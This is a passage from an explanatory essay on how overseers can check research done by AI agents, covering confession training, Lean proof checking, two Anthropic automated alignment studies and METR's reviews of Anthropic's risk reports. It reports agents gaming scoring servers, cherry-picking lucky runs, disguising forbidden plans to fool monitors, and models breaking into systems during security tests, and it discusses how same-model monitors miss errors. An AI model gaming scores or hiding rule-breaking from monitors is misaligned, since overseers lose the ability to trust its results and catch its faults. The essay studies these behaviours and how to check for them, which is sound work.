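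Developers can train models to be more forthcoming. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write a separate report after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission could not lower the answer's score. When the model had misled the user in its answer, it often admitted this in the report, and training modestly improved the admissions.

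That is encouraging, but the method relies on a judge to decide whether the report is honest, so a model may face no penalty for failing to report a shortcut that the judge can't see. A model also can't report an error it hasn't detected, such as a leak in its own code.

A misconduct committee doesn't simply accept an accused scientist's account. Schön said his mistakes were honest, and the committee still compared his figures. But a scientist's account carries some weight, because the scientist was there, remembers at least part of what happened and risks a penalty for lying. An AI agent generates its account from whatever material is available to it. If someone opens a new session and asks about last week's experiment, the agent may have only the paper to draw on, in which case its answer provides no further evidence.

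Unlike a committee questioning a person, overseers can restore the session to the moment before the question, ask the question 50 times in different words and compare the answers. They can also run the task again with the shortcut removed and see whether the score falls sharply. An admission is more useful than a denial because the overseer then knows which part of the log to read. It isn't proof, since a model under pressure may agree that it did something it never did.

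### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, an overseer can often check a result without relying on the agent's account of its work. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, whether or not whoever wrote the proof was honest.

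In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced by an internal model, that reported progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did. This is only weak evidence that checked proofs are safer, because the same error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no code.

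Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a careless Lean version that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. An error that makes a statement trivially true is worse. If someone accidentally states a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof at once, because there are no such numbers.

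Experts can often read the statement easily, but not always. In October the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right may be that Axiom's system proved it, since a list with a group missing would be false and could not be proved.

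The code may also prove less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had posted code with each paper but had never said that the code proved the main theorem.

In another example, OpenAI posted six papers in December disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the shape of a four-dimensional sphere in one mathematical sense but not in a stricter one. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). A reader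 who hears that "the proof is checked" needs to know which of these results the check covers.

Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long, and Xena's computer ran out of memory while checking it. The check worked only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A proof can also include, through dishonesty or carelessness, an extra assumption, called an axiom, from which the theorem follows trivially. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package site Reservoir, guards against this. A person writes the statement and lists the permitted axioms in one file, the agent writes the proof in another, and the tool checks the proof against the statement and the list. It can also run a second, independently written kernel in case the first has a bug, as Lean's has had.

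Even a perfect check does not show who deserves credit, because the kernel would accept the same code whether the agent found the idea itself or took it from a human's unpublished draft. To settle that, investigators need correspondence, drafts and dates, as they did for ghostwritten papers.

Selective reporting is also much less of a problem in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), but the failures don't make the successful proofs any less valid. In experimental research, by contrast, an agent that tested 4,000 useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would find about 200 that appeared to work. A paper on one of those would look convincing to anyone who didn't know about the other 3,999.

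Most fields fall between these cases. Another team can rerun a computer experiment if it has the files, but Shen and colleagues show that the files are often missing and that a rerun may not reveal a false description. A laboratory experiment is harder to repeat, and a historian's or sociologist's interpretation can't be rerun. The harder it is to check the output, the more an overseer depends on knowing how the agent produced it.

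### Who answers for the result

An agent can't commit misconduct under the US rule, because the rule's definition of a person doesn't include software. Shen and colleagues classify a mismatch the same way whether or not the agent produced it deliberately, which is enough for correcting the paper.

To decide what else to check, the overseer also needs to know what caused a false number. If it came from a bug, the overseer can fix the program and rerun the experiments that used it. If it came from a tendency to present failed runs as successes, everything else by the same model is suspect, as Stapel's other papers were. The overseer can investigate the cause by replaying the task to see how often the false number comes back, and whether it still does when the instructions forbid it. This doesn't require a theory of what the agent wanted. The legal concept of intent therefore has little use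 for agents, but it still matters whether the problem is likely to happen again.

Any misconduct finding would be against the researcher, not the agent. As with readings that a chatbot invents, it would depend on what she did about a risk she knew of. When an agent runs the study, reading only the draft does not address that risk. If she reran the main experiment, compared the code with the methods section and still missed a subtle leak, a committee should treat the result as an honest error.

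Journals already hold the named authors responsible for everything in a paper, including the parts an AI produced. That works if the authors have time to check the work. Someone who signs 50 agent-written papers a year can't check each one properly, so her signature shows only who is to blame. A journal could instead ask who checked each main result and how, which would at least make it obvious when no one had checked a result.

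When a company publishes its agents' work itself, a reader who reports an error may have no editor, university or funder to appeal to if the company disagrees. OpenAI did withdraw its three manuscripts within a day, far faster than most journals would, and publicly gave the reason.

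## Checking automated alignment research

When an AI agent does alignment research, a false result can affect more than the paper that reports it. A developer may use the agent's method to train its next model, or cite the agent's experiments as evidence that the model is safe to release. That model may then carry out the next round of research.

The agent may also have the fault it is studying. In one of the two studies described below, agents assigned to fix problems such as deception sometimes tried to mislead the software that reviewed their plans.

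Many alignment questions also have no agreed score. A program that classifies X-rays is right or wrong about each image, but nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and record what it does. Researchers have to measure something easier and judge how much it reveals about the original question. Anthropic's two studies were a relatively easy case because both used questions with a numerical score, yet agents gamed the scoring in both.

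### Nine agents and one score

The first study, published in April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a more capable model learns from a small model's labels, many of which are wrong. The aim is to get the capable model to perform well despite the wrong labels. People may one day face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task.

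Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

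Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with its own workspace and a different suggested starting point, and shared their findings and code. They recovered 97% within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

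The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, and used the scores to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect luck on that particular test.

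The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model, since some models were right more often.
- Agents trained with many random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of training), kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
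- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the company detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

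Some of the shortcuts also passed a test designed to expose them. The researchers had set aside harder maths and coding questions to see whether a method worked on unfamiliar material. This test could only catch shortcuts that failed on the new questions, and these worked there too.

The agents' best method for chat preferences carried over to other subjects, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it raised the score by half a point, which was within the range of chance.

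Anthropic's summary calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective. But according to Wen and colleagues, that method had recovered 78% of the gap, while another had recovered 93%. The best method may never have been tested in production, so the failure on Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence against the agents' work than the summary implies. The 97% result still comes from two small models and one dataset.

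### Ten faults and a stricter procedure

In the second study, which came out in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking. The paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The original version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

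Five agents, this time built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. Each score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall.

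Before training anything, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, the data and why it expected the method to work. The system locked that paper and later posted it alongside the result, so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome.

A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained on text written by the agent or a larger model. Another monitor compared the code with the frozen paper. It rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. The scoring program accepted only the exact code that had been approved.

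For each fault, Chen and colleagues also kept one held-out test. They stored it under a separate user account on the computer, where the agents' account had no permission to read it. The agents knew that such a test existed but never saw it.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, the lowest result, and 96% for reward hacking, the highest. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

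For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues are right not to treat this as a direct comparison.

The check for side effects was weak. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Instruction-following fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance could explain any one of those drops, but probably not all ten. The researchers later changed the abstract's description of the methods from "preserving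 general capability" to "largely preserving" it.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a model then grades the responses. It was an independent test in the main study because nobody had used it to choose methods. In this experiment, Sonnet 5 worked directly to raise the Petri score, so the 65% doesn't show how the corrected model would do on a test Sonnet 5 had not targeted.

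### How the study judged suspected cheating

After the runs, a monitor scanned the transcripts behind all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged transcript in full and decided whether the agent had cheated. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In one, this was described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. Some cases belong to more than one group.

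Among human researchers, rerunning an experiment until it works is usually considered a questionable research practice, while disguising a forbidden plan is closer to fraud. Disguise is also more worrying in an alignment researcher, because it shows that the agent understood the rule and tried to hide breaking it. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three because of its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became a reported result.

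The 2.4% covers only what Opus 4.8 recognised as cheating. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning. The company warns that future models may not do so.

People could test that optimism by reading a random sample of the 1,562 transcripts that Opus 4.8 did not confirm as cheating, but the sample would have to be large. If they read 100 and found no cheating, the true rate could still be about 3%, or around 47 missed cases, which is more than the monitor found. A quicker way to measure how many cases the monitor misses would be to give it some transcripts known to contain cheating, mixed in with the others.

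### The safeguards and their human counterparts

Most of these safeguards resemble something that journals, universities or other laboratories already use.

| Safeguard in Anthropic's research | Counterpart in human research | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Method paper frozen before any result | Preregistration | An agent can freeze 150 plans and report the best |
| Monitors that read the code | Access to raw data and records | The monitor may be the same model as the researcher |
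| Held-out test that agents cannot open | Evidence kept by a third party | The same company runs both accounts |
| Repeating the method on a larger model | Independent replication | The same team did both |
| Review by an outside organisation | Outside investigators | The company decides what reviewers may see and publish |

Preregistration means filing a study's plan before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from claiming they had been looking for whatever they found. It also lets others compare the plan with the published paper, as Gøtzsche and his colleagues did with the Danish trial protocols. The August study enforced preregistration more strictly than most human research does, because an agent could not get a score without a frozen paper.

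But a frozen plan is less informative when many plans can be tried quickly. A clinical trial takes years, so few researchers could register 150 and publish only the successful one. Agents can do that in two days. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts there were. They can find this out for the August study because its leaderboard ranked every scored method and the published results give the number tried for each fault.

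The code checks clearly improve on human practice. A university normally compares a paper with its records only after someone complains, which may be years later. In the August study, software made that comparison for every method before training began. The audits of other research agents found many papers with descriptions that didn't match their code, and checking before training should catch much of that.

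Replication is the weakest safeguard so far. Running a method on a larger model shows that it doesn't depend on one small model, but the same researchers chose the benchmarks, the larger models and the scoring method. Anthropic has released the code for both studies, so another laboratory could repeat the work with its own benchmarks.

### When the monitor is the same model

Misconduct committees exclude members with a conflict of interest because a friend or rival of the accused might want a particular result. A monitor built on the same model that did the research is likely to miss the same problems, even if it gains nothing by approving bad work.

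How much this matters depends on the type of fault. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it plans to disguise a forbidden step, another copy of the model can read the plan as well as any other reader. But if the agent has missed a resemblance between its training data and the test, the copy may miss it for the same reason. If a monitor misses 20% of such errors, adding a second monitor that makes unrelated mistakes would cut the misses to 4%, but adding a copy of the first might leave them close to 20%.

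A monitor from another developer should therefore find errors that a copy of the model being monitored would not, although models trained on similar text will still miss some of the same ones. People make different mistakes from models, but they can't read every transcript. They would be most useful reading the code and transcripts behind the few results a developer intends to act on, plus a random sample of the rest.

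### Errors that reviewers cannot see

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead its overseers even if no agent tries to. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people misjudge in a consistent direction, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model.

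They argue that training makes this worse. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice, and the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". As agents produce more work, reviewers have less time for each piece, and some arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

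Even correct studies can support a wrong conclusion if their uncertainties are linked. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one agent are especially likely to share such assumptions.

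Other sciences correct errors like these over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get that chance, because researchers could discover their mistake by releasing a dangerous model.

They consider two remedies. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over. But people would have to be able to judge the harder task to measure whether it had. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but the answers are hard to combine when they depend on each other.

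This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't establish how common such errors will be. Past cases of human misconduct give it some support. Stapel's reviewers missed obvious impossibilities in his data for years because his results were what they expected. An agent trained to produce work that reviewers approve of could unintentionally exploit the same weakness.

Chen and colleagues reply that this danger is smaller for the work they automated, because they judged whether a method succeeded using benchmarks chosen in advance. The original version of their paper put this more strongly, contrasting "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". They were right to drop both phrases in the revision, since AI models grade some of the benchmarks. In the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the Petri audits and judged them.

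The reply is right about whether a score went up, but it doesn't settle whether a higher score means a more trustworthy model. Chen and colleagues accept that their tests are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use. Someone still has to choose the benchmarks and decide what they show. After the April study, Anthropic itself suggested that evaluation could replace ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

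### What outside reviewers can establish

Developers combine many such results into an overall judgement about risk, as Anthropic did in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The section on misalignment argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak evidence because Claude is judging its own safety.

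METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had probably been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

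So the company and its reviewers agreed on the conclusion but not on the reasons for it. The difference matters because a model's limited capabilities are reassuring only until the developer trains a more capable model.

The reviewers saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, but anyone who had only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, just as readers trust a result too much when a scientist leaves out the experiments that failed.

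The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal report, so the reviewers could find gaps in Anthropic's argument but could not search the underlying transcripts for examples the company had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The first assessments under this arrangement, published in November, looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

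Giving reviewers access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers.

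METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its public risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it described a factor above two as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

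Outside review can also prompt a company to correct its work. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic revised it. Preparing evidence for outsiders can help too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), they contained a fourth case.

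Like the US Office of Research Integrity, METR works largely from a file compiled by the institution under review. But a university that takes federal money has to investigate and hand over its file, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company.

### Checking a claim about deception

Suppose an agent tries 150 training methods and reports that the best one makes a small model far more honest. Before training, the model gave deceptive answers in 60% of test conversations. Afterwards it did so in 13%. An overseer could check the claim in this order:

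1. Confirm that the training and the tests took place, using computer records that the agent could not edit. This rules out an invented result.
2. Compare the code that ran with the method paper frozen beforehand. This rules out a false description and an explanation made up afterwards.
3. Search the training data for test questions, close copies and imitations of the test's format. This rules out most direct coaching for the test.
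4. Test the same trained model again on new conversations. This removes the advantage of picking the luckiest result. If all 150 methods really left 20% of answers deceptive, and the agent tested each on a different set of 200 conversations, the best would score about 13% by chance. A retest would give about 20%, still a large improvement on 60%.
5. Check what the model does when nobody is pressing it to lie. A model that refuses to answer or never commits itself will tell few lies, and one that contradicts every user will resist false claims but also reject true ones. Ordinary questions and true statements rule out these empty forms of honesty. General tests show whether the model has lost other abilities.
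6. Use a held-out test with a different kind of deception. If the agent trained the model to resist flattery and bribes, the new test might give it a sales target that rewards lying. This rules out a method that works only on the original benchmark.
7. Look for signs that the model recognises tests, and try situations that resemble ordinary use. This makes it less likely that the model is honest only when it detects a test, but can't rule it out.
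8. Have another team apply the method to a different and larger model, working from the written description. This rules out an effect peculiar to one model and any dependence on a step the description leaves out.
9. Have people read a sample of the conversations, including some that the automated judge marked as honest. This shows whether the score measures what they would call deception.

The early checks establish what the agent did, and the later ones establish what the result means. If the first check fails, there is no need to run the rest, but a failure at the sixth still leaves a true, narrower finding that the method improves one benchmark.

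The deception result in the August study passes many of these checks. The best method closed 82% of the distance to a perfect score on a model with about two billion parameters. It also improved the held-out score, the Petri audit results and the results on a model 4.5 times larger. Its central idea, which it shared with the best human proposal, was to train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. That agreement makes the method easier for people to understand and evaluate.

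The result is weakest on the fifth check, because deception was one of the faults for which instruction-following dropped by 9.5 to 12 points. An outside team would still have to repeat the work. Even then, passing all nine checks would show only that the method works on models of about the size tested. A developer who wants to use it on a much more capable model has to judge whether that model would lie for the same reasons, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get this kind of judgement wrong.
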